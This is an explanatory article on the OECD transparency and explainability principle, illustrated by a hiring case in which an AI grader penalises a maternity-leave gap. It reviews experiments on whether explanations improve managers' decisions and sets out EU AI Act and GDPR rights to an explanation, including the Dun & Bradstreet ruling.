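# Transparency and explainability as an AI ethics principle, and whether explanations change managers' ethical decisions

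## AI recommendations, explanations and the manager who decides

Transparency and explainability form one of the standard principles of AI ethics. It holds that organisations that build or use artificial intelligence should be open about doing so and able to tell people how a system arrived at its output. A prominent version from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, is *Transparency and explainability (Principle 1.3)*, which calls for understandable information about an output "where feasible and useful".

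The principle applies to ordinary management because AI systems now grade job applicants and estimate whether borrowers will repay, while a person, often a manager, makes the final choice. An explanation is information shown to that person alongside the AI's output about why the system produced it. In theory, it helps them catch a bad recommendation before it harms somebody. Experiments on whether it does so in practice differ in the explanations shown, the people recruited and the definition of a good decision.

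### One recommendation, four displays

Suppose a logistics company needs a shift supervisor and has two applicants left. An AI system, which its vendor trained on the records of past supervisors, grades Applicant A, a man, 71 out of 100 and Applicant B, a woman, 64. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) showed human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany a very similar comparison on screen. The two applicants appeared side by side, with plus and minus grades for each characteristic and an overall grade underneath.

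The simplest version of the screen shows only the two numerical grades and the words "Recommended: Applicant A". The manager can agree or disagree, but she can check the grades only against her own reading of the two CVs.

A feature attribution gives each input a weight for its share in the grade:

| Input | Applicant A | Applicant B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting grade (average applicant) | 50 | 50 |
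| Supervisory experience | +9 | +8 |
| Interview score | +6 | +12 |
| Education | +2 | +2 |
| Longest gap in employment | +4 | −8 |
| **Grade** | **71** | **64** |

The table shows the manager that A is ahead only because of the employment gap. B interviewed better and is nearly level on experience. The gap accounts for a 12-point difference between them, and without that row B leads by 72 to 67. Suppose B's gap was a maternity leave. Sex is a protected attribute, a characteristic on which the law forbids discrimination. The system never received sex as an input, but it did receive the gap, which here is a proxy, meaning an input that is not itself protected but carries information about a protected attribute. A manager who knows how B spent that year can find the problem in the table, but will miss it if she skims down to the totals.

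A counterfactual explanation describes what would have had to be different for the output to change: "With no employment gap longer than three months, Applicant B would have received 76, and the system would have recommended her." It includes no weights to compare and no information about the interview. It draws the manager's attention directly to the gap, but she still has to work out why the gap matters.

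The last display is a written rationale from a language model: "Applicant A brings steady, uninterrupted experience and interviewed well. Applicant B made an excellent impression at interview, but her recent record offers less continuity. On balance Applicant A is the safer appointment." This reads well and is probably easy to accept. The word "continuity" refers to Applicant B's maternity leave, which a busy manager could miss. Fluent prose also doesn't guarantee that continuity was the reason for the grade. An explanation is faithful if it reports what actually determined the model's output, and a reader can't tell whether it does from how it looks.

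### Transparency, explainability and interpretability

People use the terms transparency, explainability and interpretability loosely. Liao and Varshney (2021), in *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)*, describe the definitions as "in a bit of flux" but say they share the aim of making AI understandable by people. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) draws clearer distinctions in *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of its risk framework, which it is now revising. In NIST's definitions, transparency concerns "what happened" in a system, explainability concerns "how" it made a decision, and interpretability concerns "why", including what the decision means to the user.

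In the hiring case, transparency would mean that the company tells the manager and the applicants that an AI grades applications, what records the vendor trained it on, and how often it is wrong. The company could disclose all this without explaining why B got a 64. Explainability means that someone can give the reason for the score in terms people understand, and the table of weights is one attempt to do so.

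Interpretability is the hardest of these words to define. For NIST it concerns the meaning of an output in context, so here it would be what the manager can infer from a 64 about B as a future supervisor. Machine-learning researchers more often use the word for a model simple enough to read directly, such as a short decision tree. A complex model needs a separate method to generate explanations afterwards, and Liao and Varshney point out that most such methods produce approximations.

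A company can be open about using a system that nobody can explain, and it can attach an explanation to every grade without telling applicants that an AI was involved. Openness doesn't make a system fair or accurate, as NIST notes, but it is hard to tell whether an opaque system is either.

### Who the explanation is for

Liao and Varshney list five groups who want explanations: developers debugging a model, business owners deciding whether to adopt it, decision-makers, the people it affects, and regulators. Once the grader is in use, the most important readers are the manager, Applicant B and an auditor, who need different things from an explanation.

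The manager has limited time to judge this recommendation. She wants to know why A scored higher, and Liao and Varshney match "why" questions with feature attributions. But *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) observes that managers also use explanations to justify an AI system's outputs to customers, clients and others. That purpose can conflict with checking the outputs. She could easily use the paragraph about continuity to defend the grade afterwards, but it would give her little help in testing it.

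Applicant B, the affected person, wants to know what she could change or whether she has grounds to contest the result. Counterfactuals suit the first question, but hers is useless as advice because she can't undo leave she has already taken. It is still very useful as the basis of a complaint. *On the Impact of Explanations on Understanding of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2023) draws a similar contrast between a company deploying a system, which may want to know whether it informs employees' decisions and cuts costs, and affected people, who may want to know whether it discriminates. The OECD defines explainability with people like B in mind. Experiments on how people use AI recommendations put participants in the manager's role, so they can't show whether B would understand her grade or manage to challenge it.

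An auditor, whether a regulator or someone inside the company, looks for patterns and cannot tell from one table whether the gap lowers women's grades in general. To find out, the auditor needs hiring outcomes by sex, along with either the weights for hundreds of applicants or an overview of how the whole model behaves.

### Following the AI and overriding it

Reliance is how often a decision-maker follows the AI's recommendation. It is behaviour, whereas trust is an attitude, so a manager may distrust the grader and still follow it because she has forty applications to clear by Friday. An override is a final decision that goes against the recommendation. Over-reliance means following the AI when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. Appropriate reliance means following it when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Judging whether a high override rate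 is good or bad therefore requires knowing whether the recommendations people overrode were right.

Agreement is an imperfect sign of reliance. If the manager preferred A before she saw any grades, and then hires A, the AI may have had no influence. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments. In most of them, participants answered twice, once before seeing the AI's advice and once after. Twenty of the 22 used novices, which seriously limits what we can conclude about managers from this literature.

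Judging whether a recommendation is wrong also requires a standard. Gaudeul and colleagues used performance on a timed adding task that real people, the job applicants, had completed. The human-resources participants were paid according to how many sums their chosen applicant got right. A recommendation can be correct by this standard and still discriminate. The team trained one hiring model that used gender and nationality and another that left both out. The discriminatory model was more accurate, at 0.913 against 0.845, though the team had no separate test set to confirm the figures. A manager who rejected its correct recommendations on principle would count as under-relying on the AI.

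### What counts as an ethical decision

Appropriate reliance therefore can't stand in for ethical decision-making, and researchers who study ethical decisions measure several quite different outcomes.

Gaudeul and colleagues measure discrimination as how far an applicant's gender or nationality shifts the choice once the analysis accounts for the other characteristics. *Corrupted by Algorithms?* (2023) studies honesty by having participants read advice and then report a die roll, with more money for a higher number. Honest reports would average 3.5. After participants read AI-generated advice that encouraged dishonesty, reports averaged about 4.6, so some people lied, although it is impossible to tell which ones.

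In *The Impact of AI Risk Scores on Business Managers' Ethical Decision-Making*, Domin and Klawitter (2025) count it as unethical to deploy an AI system that carries more risk than the company accepts. They analysed answers from 955 people with management experience, who rated on a ten-point scale how likely they were to deploy a system. Some read that the system had "too much ethical risk" and others that it had "an AI risk score of 25%". Such a score summarises the ethical risk of deploying a system in a single number, but does not explain any particular output.

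Other experiments present people with moral dilemmas, such as whether to sacrifice one person to save several, and test whether advice changes their answers. Because people disagree about the right answer, a change is evidence that the advice influenced the decision, but it is not enough to show that the decision improved.

All of these problems can arise in filling the supervisor's job. Marking B down for a maternity leave is discrimination. Telling her afterwards that A interviewed better would be a lie. If the company limits the risk it accepts from hiring tools, somebody should have asked whether this one should be used. And if B would lose her visa without the job, the manager may face a dilemma that no policy settles. A display that helps with one of these problems may not help with the others, and averaging an effect on die-roll reports with an effect on hiring would produce a number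 with no clear meaning.

### Isolating the effect of an explanation

If managers who see an AI's grades with weights choose better than managers who work alone, the grades alone might account for the improvement. To separate the effect of the explanation from that of the recommendation, an experiment needs to randomly assign managers to three groups: one with no AI, one that sees only the recommendation, and one that sees the recommendation with its explanation. Comparing the first two groups then shows the effect of the AI recommendation, and comparing the last two shows the effect of adding the explanation.

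Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues (2020), in *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, ran this design with 300 online workers. Participants read short profiles and judged either whether a defendant would reoffend or whether a person had a high income. On income, people who saw recommendations with explanations were significantly more accurate than people with no AI (p < 0.001, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference this large less than once in a thousand times). People who saw recommendations without explanations were also more accurate than people with no AI (p < 0.01), and the two AI groups did not differ significantly (p = 0.28). Without this second AI group, the explanations would have seemed to cause the improvement. On reoffending, neither kind of recommendation improved accuracy significantly.

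Explanations did a little better in a nutrition task. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) asked 102 online workers to judge the fat content of meals from photographs. Accuracy was 46% with no AI, 68% with a bare recommendation and 74% with an explanation, so 22 of the 28 points gained came with the recommendation alone. The two comparison groups had only 18 and 19 people. The simulated AI was right 75% of the time, so participants could have matched the explanation group by accepting every recommendation.

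Gaudeul and colleagues' participants are far more relevant, but their design is less suitable for testing the effect of explanations. Of their 1,411 professionals, 460 worked without AI, 474 with the model that ignored gender and nationality, and 477 with the discriminatory one. Both AI groups saw the plus and minus grades, so the experiment can compare AI with no AI, and a fairer model with a less fair one, but it cannot isolate the effect of the explanation.

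### Why opinions are weaker evidence than decisions

Many researchers also ask participants whether they found an explanation helpful, or whether they trust the system. These answers are easy to collect, but a company that relies on them may choose explanations that help people catch fewer of the AI's errors. In the nutrition experiment, people in the explanation group saw both lists of ingredients the AI had recognised and photographs of meals it treated as similar. Most preferred the AI with the ingredient lists (63%) and said they trusted it more (65%). When the AI was wrong, though, they answered correctly only 48% of the time with the lists, compared with 63% with the photographs.

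Buçinca and colleagues had another 183 people predict the AI's answer instead of making their own decision, a common shortcut in this research. Most of this group favoured the photographs, reversing the earlier preference. The researchers suspect that people have to study an explanation to predict the AI's answer but can skip it when making their own decision.

Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, compared useful explanations with empty ones. Their 189 online participants practised choosing the best age to claim US Social Security benefits. An AI gave one group useful explanations (a long lifespan makes it worth filing later), another group empty restatements (filing at 70 produces the most benefits) and a third group no explanations. In a later test without help, the average error was 2.52 years after useful explanations, 3.05 after empty ones and 2.87 after none. Only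 the difference between useful and empty explanations was statistically significant, though participants given useful explanations earned larger bonuses than either of the other groups. Participants were equally satisfied with the AI whether its explanations were useful or empty.

Opinions and behaviour are somewhat related. *Perceived System Predictability* (2026) cites work in which people's sense that a system is explainable correlates strongly with trust but only modestly with accuracy. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants who expressed more reliance on an AI also used its explanations more often in their final decisions (correlation 0.26). That accounts for about 7% of the variation between people, so a hiring manager's statement that she relies on the grader is very weak evidence that she reads the row on employment gaps.

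## What the OECD principle asks for and how law has made it binding

Principle 1.3 calls for explanations for people like Applicant B, while other principles cover the manager. European law has since turned parts of the text into legal duties. Companies owe some of these duties to applicants and others to the business that uses the system, and several don't apply yet.

### Who adopted the principle

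Principle 1.3 is one of five in the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). More than 50 experts from governments, companies, trade unions, civil society and universities met four times between September 2018 and February 2019 to work out what the principles should contain, and an OECD committee drafted the Recommendation from their work. The OECD Council adopted it at ministerial level on 22 May 2019, making it the first intergovernmental standard on AI. A month later, G20 leaders welcomed principles drawn from it. The Council updated the definition of an AI system in November 2023 and revised the principles on 3 May 2024.

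An OECD Recommendation is not legally binding. Governments that adhere to it, including some outside the OECD, make a political commitment, and the OECD expects them to do their best to implement it. Applicant B couldn't sue anyone under Principle 1.3 alone. The OECD reviews how governments implement the Recommendation, and in its 2024 review it called the text a "significant and useful international reference", though it was assessing its own work.

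The Recommendation also calls directly on "AI actors", a term that covers organisations and individuals who deploy or operate AI. In the hiring example, both the vendor that built the grader and the logistics company that uses it are AI actors. The manager is arguably one too, because she operates the system. If so, she also owes B an explanation.

### The four clauses in 2019 and since 2024

Under Principle 1.3, AI actors should provide "meaningful information, appropriate to the context" for four purposes. The OECD's May 2024 revision kept all four but reworded three. The table compares the current text with the previous version.

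| Purpose | 2019 wording | Wording since May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| General understanding | A general understanding of AI systems | The same, "including their capabilities and limitations" |
| Awareness | People should know when they are interacting with AI, including at work | Unchanged |
| Understanding an output | Affected people should be able to understand the outcome (no details of what to tell them) | "Where feasible and useful", plain information on data sources or inputs and on "factors, processes and/or logic" |
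| Challenging an output | People whom the system affects adversely should be able to challenge the outcome, using plain information on "the factors, and the logic" | The same people should get information that lets them challenge the output (no details of what it includes) |

The small addition to the clause on general understanding is useful because the vendor should now say what the grader does badly as well as how it works, for instance that it can't tell a maternity leave from a year of unemployment. A brochure about how the grader works might have satisfied the old wording.

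The awareness clause covers "stakeholders", meaning everyone involved in or affected by an AI system, so it includes both the manager and B. B only uploads a CV and may never interact with the grader in the ordinary sense, but under the OECD's commentary on the principle, disclosure should also cover the use of AI in a prediction, recommendation or decision.

The clause on understanding an output is the one that calls for explanations. It applies to recommendations as well as decisions, so the company can't avoid it by saying a manager made the final decision. The information is meant for "those affected by an AI system", not for a decision-maker who wants to know whether to trust a grade.

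The most important change in 2024 was to move the information about factors and logic from the clause on challenging an outcome, where it was in 2019, to the clause on understanding an output, where the condition "where feasible and useful" applies to it. The OECD also added data sources and processes to the list, but joined the items with "and/or", so a company may be able to choose among them. B can now expect to hear what kind of records the grader used, if telling her is feasible and useful. The text doesn't specify who judges that, or to whom the information has to be useful.

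The clause on challenges has no such condition. B could argue that she can't contest her 64 without knowing about the employment gap, so the company should tell her about it even if this is inconvenient. The company could reply that the clause no longer mentions factors or logic, so a description of its appeals procedure is enough. The principle's wording could support either side, but the OECD's commentary gives B some support because it still describes explanations as a means of challenging an outcome.

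### Why the OECD doesn't ask for full disclosure

The OECD gives practical reasons for these limits in its commentary. It says that disclosure should be in proportion to the importance of the interaction, and that the spread of AI may make some notices less desirable, effective or feasible. Someone who sees AI notices on every web page will presumably stop reading them.

Transparency in the OECD's sense doesn't generally require a company to publish source code or datasets. These may be too technical to help anybody understand an outcome, and they may be trade secrets. The grader's code would be close to useless to B, who needs one fact about how it treated her employment record.

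The OECD also warns that explanations can reduce accuracy, weaken privacy and security, and cost money. It argues that making a system explainable may require its developer to cut the number of variables until people can follow them, and in a complex problem the smaller set may predict less well. This is a real drawback for a company that replaces a complex model with one simple enough to read. It is a weaker objection to explanations that a separate method produces afterwards, since these leave the model unchanged.

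Even in the simple hiring case, a full account of why A scored higher than B would compromise A's privacy by revealing A's interview score and employment history to B. Security could suffer if applicants learned the exact weights and wrote their CVs to match. The OECD adds that the complexity and cost of providing explanations may disproportionately disadvantage small and medium-sized companies.

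The form of an explanation can therefore depend on the context, including how significant the outcome is. The OECD suggests that an explanation could give the main factors in a decision, the factors that determined it, the data, logic or algorithm behind the specific outcome, or the reason similar-looking circumstances led to a different result. The last option suits B well because it would tell her what separated her from A. The company could provide this explanation by telling her how the gap affected her grade, without disclosing anything about A.

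### How the manager comes into it

Under Principle 1.2, AI actors should respect human rights, including non-discrimination, and set up safeguards "such as capacity for human agency and oversight". The 2019 wording was "capacity for human determination". The revised text also says that safeguards should address misuse and uses outside a system's intended purpose. This principle would be the relevant one if the logistics company took a tool meant for choosing new supervisors and used it to decide whom to lay off.

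Principle 1.5 makes AI actors accountable, according to their roles, for the proper functioning of their systems and for respecting the other principles. They should keep track of datasets, processes and decisions so that somebody can later analyse the outputs and respond to inquiries. This traceability duty was part of the principle on robustness and safety until 2024, when the OECD moved it to 1.5 and so tied record-keeping more closely to answering for a decision. If B complains, the company needs to know what the grader showed the manager and what she did with it.

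Neither principle requires that the manager receive an explanation. The OECD does say that readers should consider the principles together, and it is hard to see how anyone could oversee a system that displays only "64". But the manager's responsibility to oversee the AI is a reason to show her an explanation only if the explanation helps her notice bad recommendations, which is an empirical question.

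### Who owes an explanation to whom

Under the EU AI Act, a provider is a company that develops an AI system and puts it on the market, and a deployer is an organisation that uses it. In the hiring example, the vendor is the provider and the logistics company is the deployer. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, uses the term controller for an organisation that decides why and how to process personal data.

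| Instrument | Who explains | To whom | What | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD Due Diligence Guidance | Companies that develop, deploy or operate AI | Affected people, deployers and users | The logic, main parameters and possible outcomes | Voluntary |
| AI Act, Article 13 | Provider | Deployer | How to interpret the output and use the system | Applies to hiring and credit from 2 December 2027 |
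| AI Act, Article 14 | Provider, through the system's design | The person who oversees it | What that person needs to interpret or reject an output | Applies to hiring and credit from 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Deployer | An affected person who asks | The AI's role and the main elements of the decision | Formally applies since 2 August 2026 |
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Controller | A person who asks about their own data | The procedure and principles actually applied | Applies to solely automated decisions |

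### The OECD's guidance for companies

The OECD's *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* (2026) explains how multinational companies might put the AI principles into practice. OECD committees approved it on 26 January 2026, and Petterson's *Analysis of the OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* gives its publication date as 19 February. The guidance combines the AI principles with the older guidelines for multinational enterprises, in which the OECD asks companies to look for harm they cause, contribute to or are linked to through business partners. Its audience includes suppliers of data, computing power and capital, and companies outside the technology sector that use AI in their operations.

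The guidance has six steps, and transparency comes under the third, stopping and preventing harm. Companies should be able to provide "clear, accessible, and meaningful explanations" of automated decision-making, especially when a decision may significantly affect someone. An explanation should give the logic, main parameters and potential outcomes in terms the average user can understand. Where relevant, it should also include the type and source of the input data, an outline of how the system transforms that data, and the criteria and rationale for the decision.

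The commentary on Principle 1.3 defines explainability as enabling affected people to understand an outcome, while the guidance refers more broadly to "stakeholders". The guidance also recommends disclosures clear enough for deployers and users, including the hiring manager, to interpret an output and use the system appropriately. Developers need explainability too, because they can't learn from a system's failures without it.

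Because these readers need different things, the guidance suggests separate documents, ranging from short "nutrition labels" to technical reports. The OECD doesn't expect a company to publish its source code, but the company might still keep the complete code and a record of the system's parameters so that an auditor can reproduce its outputs.

None of this is compulsory. The OECD says its practical examples aren't a checklist, and that a company's efforts should be proportionate to its resources and to the severity of the harm. It describes due diligence as "not a standard of perfection, but a standard of improvement". OECD Watch, a network of civil-society groups, had lobbied for a stronger text. In *New OECD due diligence guidance for responsible AI*, it says it is disappointed that the guidance fails to identify the many risks AI poses to people and the environment, although it welcomes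 the risk-based approach.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act binds companies, and its most demanding rules apply to "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists many of these by use, including employment and credit assessment, according to the National Law Review. The rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law published as the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices. The stated reasons were that technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up the responsible authorities.

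Article 13 governs what the vendor must tell the logistics company. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 13*, a high-risk system must be transparent enough for deployers to "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". The vendor must also supply instructions for use that are correct, clear and comprehensible to the deployer. Where applicable, these must describe the system's capacity to provide information that explains its output. Article 13 does not require an explanation with every grade. A vendor could conceivably comply with a screen that shows two numbers, if the instructions told the company how to interpret them.

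Of these provisions, Article 14, which covers the person who oversees the system, is the closest to the manager's position. The vendor must design the system so that this person can understand its capacities and limitations, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on what a machine recommends. Under Article 26, the employer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

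A company can meet these conditions without showing that its managers catch any errors. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) warns in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that merely including a human is "unlikely to prevent systems from producing wrongful or harmful outcomes". It notes, for example, that a manager with the power to override a system may hesitate to use it for fear of the consequences if the system turns out to have been right.

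The Omnibus also weakened the duty to train people like her. The AI Act originally required providers and deployers to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy among their staff. They now have to take measures to support the development of that literacy because, according to the European Union, the stricter duty didn't suit every company and particularly burdened small ones. The new duty requires less but may be easier to enforce, because a supervisor can more easily check whether a company offered a course than whether its managers can interpret a table of weights.

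Other provisions deal with awareness. Since 2 August 2026, providers of chatbots and similar systems have had to make sure people know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious, as Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains. This rule covers systems that interact directly with people, so it does little for B, because the grader assesses her without interacting with her. Article 26 requires the notice she needs. Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on deployers* summarises it as a duty to inform people when a company uses high-risk AI in decisions about them, and to inform workers and their representatives before introducing such a system at work. The Omnibus postponed this part of the Act, so for hiring the duty starts in December 2027.

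### Applicant B's right to an explanation

Article 86 of the AI Act is the closest match to the OECD's explanation clause. The official text, in the European Commission's *Article 86*, covers decisions that a deployer takes based on output from a high-risk system in Annex III. The decision must have legal effects for the person or affect them in a similarly significant way, and the person must consider that it has adversely affected their health, safety or fundamental rights. Critical infrastructure is exempt. Steptoe's *What are the rights provided by the EU AI Act* gives safety components in road traffic and in gas, water and electricity supply as examples.

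B would probably qualify. The company used an Annex III system, losing a job opportunity is a serious matter, and non-discrimination is a fundamental right. Whether the impact counts as adverse depends on how she sees it, so she doesn't have to prove discrimination before asking for an explanation.

She could then obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The weights would show how the system arrived at a grade of 64, but not whether the manager read the CVs, gave the interview more importance or simply chose the higher number. To answer B properly, the company needs an account of what its manager did. If the manager can't remember why she followed the recommendation, the company has a problem even if the vendor explains the grade perfectly.

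BEUC's *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) argues that the information must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. BEUC, a European consumer organisation that campaigned for Article 86, points out that people can't challenge an unfair or mistaken decision if they don't know why a company made it. Article 86 is less explicit about the purpose of an explanation, and the phrase "main elements" gives companies a lot of discretion.

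It is unclear when B can start using the right. The Omnibus postponed Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III, but Article 86 is in Chapter IX. Holistic AI's *Article 113*, which sets out the amended timetable, lists no exception for Article 86, so the general date of 2 August 2026 applies. However, Article 86 covers only "high-risk" systems, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk are in one of the postponed sections.

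The amended Article 111 sets a transitional rule for high-risk systems already on the market before the Chapter III rules start. The AI Act applies to "operators" of these systems, including deployers, only if the design changes significantly after that date. Read literally, this could also exempt the logistics company from Article 86 until its vendor significantly changes the old grader's design. The European Union's explanation of the rule mainly covers providers and certification, so a court might read it more narrowly. Still, B would be unwise to count on Article 86 in a dispute today. The AI Act also doesn't yet require the company to tell her that it used a grader, and she can hardly ask for an explanation of a system she doesn't know about.

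### The refused phone contract

The GDPR already gives some people a right to an explanation, and the Court of Justice of the European Union's ruling in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) made it much clearer what that right includes. The case began when a mobile operator refused a customer, known as CK, a €10-a-month phone contract because an automated assessment by the credit-scoring company Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy enough. Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give CK this information, and the company objected that doing so would expose a trade secret.

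An Austrian court found in 2019 that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the law. The company had given CK a score and told her that certain socio-demographic data had received "equal weighting", which wasn't enough for her to understand how it had reached the score. The ruling became final, but the Vienna authorities refused to enforce it, saying the company had already complied, so CK went to court again.

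This time the court asked an expert what a sufficient answer would contain. The expert listed the personal data used, the mathematical formula, the value given to CK on each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The expert said the company should also supply a list of scores calculated under the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check the answer. The Austrian court then asked the EU Court of Justice how to interpret the GDPR.

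According to *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on its ruling of 27 February 2025, a controller must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied" so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. Merely handing over an algorithm isn't concise or intelligible enough. It could be appropriate to tell the person how far a variation in their data would have led to a different result.

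That suggestion is close to a counterfactual explanation, such as telling B what she would have scored without the long gap. The words "actually applied" are just as important because they in effect legally require the explanation to be faithful. The written rationale about "continuity" would meet that requirement only if it described what the system did with B's data.

The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that a company wanting to withhold information as a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. National law can't exclude access as a general rule whenever a trade secret is at stake, as an Austrian provision did. The ruling is compatible with the OECD's view that transparency doesn't generally extend to source code, but it takes the final decision about secrecy away from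 the company.

The main limit of Article 15(1)(h) is that it covers only decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. This seems to exclude B, since a manager made the choice, but an earlier ruling makes that less certain. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that in the 2023 *SCHUFA* case, also about credit scores, the Court treated the score itself as an automated decision where another company "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to enter into a contract.

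If courts apply the same reasoning to hiring, B's rights could depend on how the manager behaves. A manager who reads both CVs and regularly disagrees with the grader is making her own decision, and B would have to rely on Article 86. If she nearly always hires whoever has the higher grade, the grade may count as the decision and the GDPR would apply. The EDPS, in a paper that disclaims any legal interpretation, similarly recommends that where people rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the organisation should treat the system as if it were operating on its own. Reliance rates, which researchers collect to see whether explanations work, could therefore become evidence in a dispute about whether a company owed somebody an explanation.

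Article 86 of the AI Act applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right, so it should complement the GDPR by covering decisions in which a person had a real part. The fit is imperfect because the GDPR right centres on how the system used someone's data, while the Article 86 right centres on the AI's role in a wider decision. An applicant who doesn't know how much the manager relied on the grader won't know which right to invoke, and would be sensible to invoke both.

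### How far governments differ

Outside the EU, governments that accept the same principle have written very different rules. Giardini and Fischer (2024) compared them in *AI Transparency and Explainability* for Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital regulation around the world, and called the result a "patchwork". They sorted the requirements into three categories. Watermarking rules require a label on what an AI system produces. Disclosure rules require companies to state, without being asked, that a system is in use or how it works technically. Information rights let people request information.

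These categories serve different parts of Principle 1.3. A watermark makes viewers aware that a picture came from an AI, but it gives a rejected applicant no information about her grade. A government could therefore introduce watermarks and chatbot notices, and fairly say it was implementing the principle, while giving people like B no way to find out the reasons for a decision. Giardini and Fischer also found that governments imposing the same type of requirement differ in the details, so the duties under a shared label such as "information right" may not be the same.

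The comparison covers texts whose legal force varies widely. It uses binding regulations on generative AI, synthetic media and recommendation algorithms for China, and the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, an executive order and NIST's risk framework for the United States. The blueprint and the framework are voluntary, and President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025, six months after the comparison appeared. The comparison can therefore list two countries as having a transparency requirement when only one of them could penalise a company for ignoring it.

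A multinational employer has to deal with all of this at once. To help, the OECD's due diligence guidance matches each of its steps to provisions in other frameworks. The step that includes explanations is matched to more than a dozen, including South Korea's AI Basic Act, Japan's guidelines for business, Singapore's testing framework and several technical standards. If the logistics company uses the same grader in Vienna and Chicago, a rejected applicant in Vienna may be able to demand an account of how it used her data. An applicant in Chicago would have to look for such a right in American law, because neither the OECD principle nor NIST's framework gives her one.

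## What explanations are supposed to achieve

The OECD hopes that openness about AI will increase trust and let people understand and challenge outcomes. Philosophers have proposed other purposes and disagree about whether explanations can achieve them.

Floridi and Cowls (2019) make the broadest case for explanations in *A Unified Framework of Five Principles for AI in Society*. They compared 47 principles from six prominent sets of AI principles and found a large overlap with four principles from medical ethics: doing good, avoiding harm, respecting people's autonomy and being just. They added a fifth, explicability, which combines intelligibility (how the system works) with accountability (who is responsible for the way it works).

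In their view, the other four principles depend on this one. Nobody can tell whether a system does good or harm without understanding what it does. People can't sensibly decide whether to delegate a decision unless they know how the AI would act in their place. Justice requires knowing whom to hold responsible for a serious failure, which requires knowing why it happened.

### Six purposes and a test for each

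These are claims about what explanations make possible, and they could be false. The table applies six purposes to the hiring case, in which the grader marked Applicant B down for a gap that was maternity leave. Each test compares people who receive an explanation with people who receive only the grade or decision.

| Purpose | How the explanation should help | What would show it working |
|---|---|---|
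| Contesting a decision | B learns which reason to dispute | More mistaken decisions end in reversal, while sound ones stand |
| Catching errors | The manager sees that a grade depends on something irrelevant | She overrides more wrong recommendations without overriding more right ones |
| Exposing discrimination | The weights reveal a protected attribute or a proxy | People identify more biased systems without raising more false alarms about fair ones |
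| Making someone answerable | The account connects the result to somebody's choice | An investigator can name that person, who then has to defend or correct the choice |
| Respecting people | The company gives B reasons she can assess | B receives the real reasons in terms she could dispute |
| Earning trust | People learn how far the system deserves it | Trust rises for reliable systems and falls for unreliable ones |

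The same explanation can pass one of these tests and fail another. Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, describes an AI that diagnoses a brain tumour and highlights the parts of the scan that contributed most. A physician could use the picture to check the diagnosis, but most patients could do nothing with it. Similarly, he argues that a loan applicant who learns that the bank turned her down for a high debt-to-income ratio still doesn't know whether hers was high enough to justify a refusal.

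### Giving people grounds to contest a decision

In 2012 and 2013 Kyle Behm applied for several low-skill service jobs he was qualified for, and every employer turned him down. All the applications involved personality tests, and a friend told him he had scored "red", the lowest result. Behm had been diagnosed with bipolar disorder about eighteen months earlier. His father, a retired lawyer, suspected discrimination and complained to the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces employment discrimination law.

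Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, suggests that Behm probably wouldn't have complained if his father had not been a lawyer, even with the same evidence. Applicants often don't know why an employer considers a test result or a credit score relevant, so they can't tell whether it is a poor reason to reject them. She concludes that people need to know the rule the employer applied and the reasons for having it.

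Vredenburgh treats a right as a limit on the discretion of people with power. To establish one, she has to show that it protects an important and widespread interest, that alternatives would protect it less well, and that the burden it imposes is tolerable. The interest here is "informed self-advocacy", the ability to have a say in the rules, plan around them and correct mistakes. A welfare claimant who doesn't know the rules can't do any of these. Vredenburgh thinks the interest matters most in hierarchies that people can't realistically avoid.

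Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, propose explaining a decision by saying how a different input would have changed the output. They discuss these counterfactuals as a way for people to understand a decision, contest it and alter future ones. Counterfactuals are easier to supply because a company can give them without opening the "black box", a model whose workings people can't follow.

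This is an advantage if the vendor can't explain its model or wants to keep it secret. But B could learn that she would have scored 76 without the gap and not know why the company thinks a gap matters. She might still need someone like Behm's father to tell her that she has a case.

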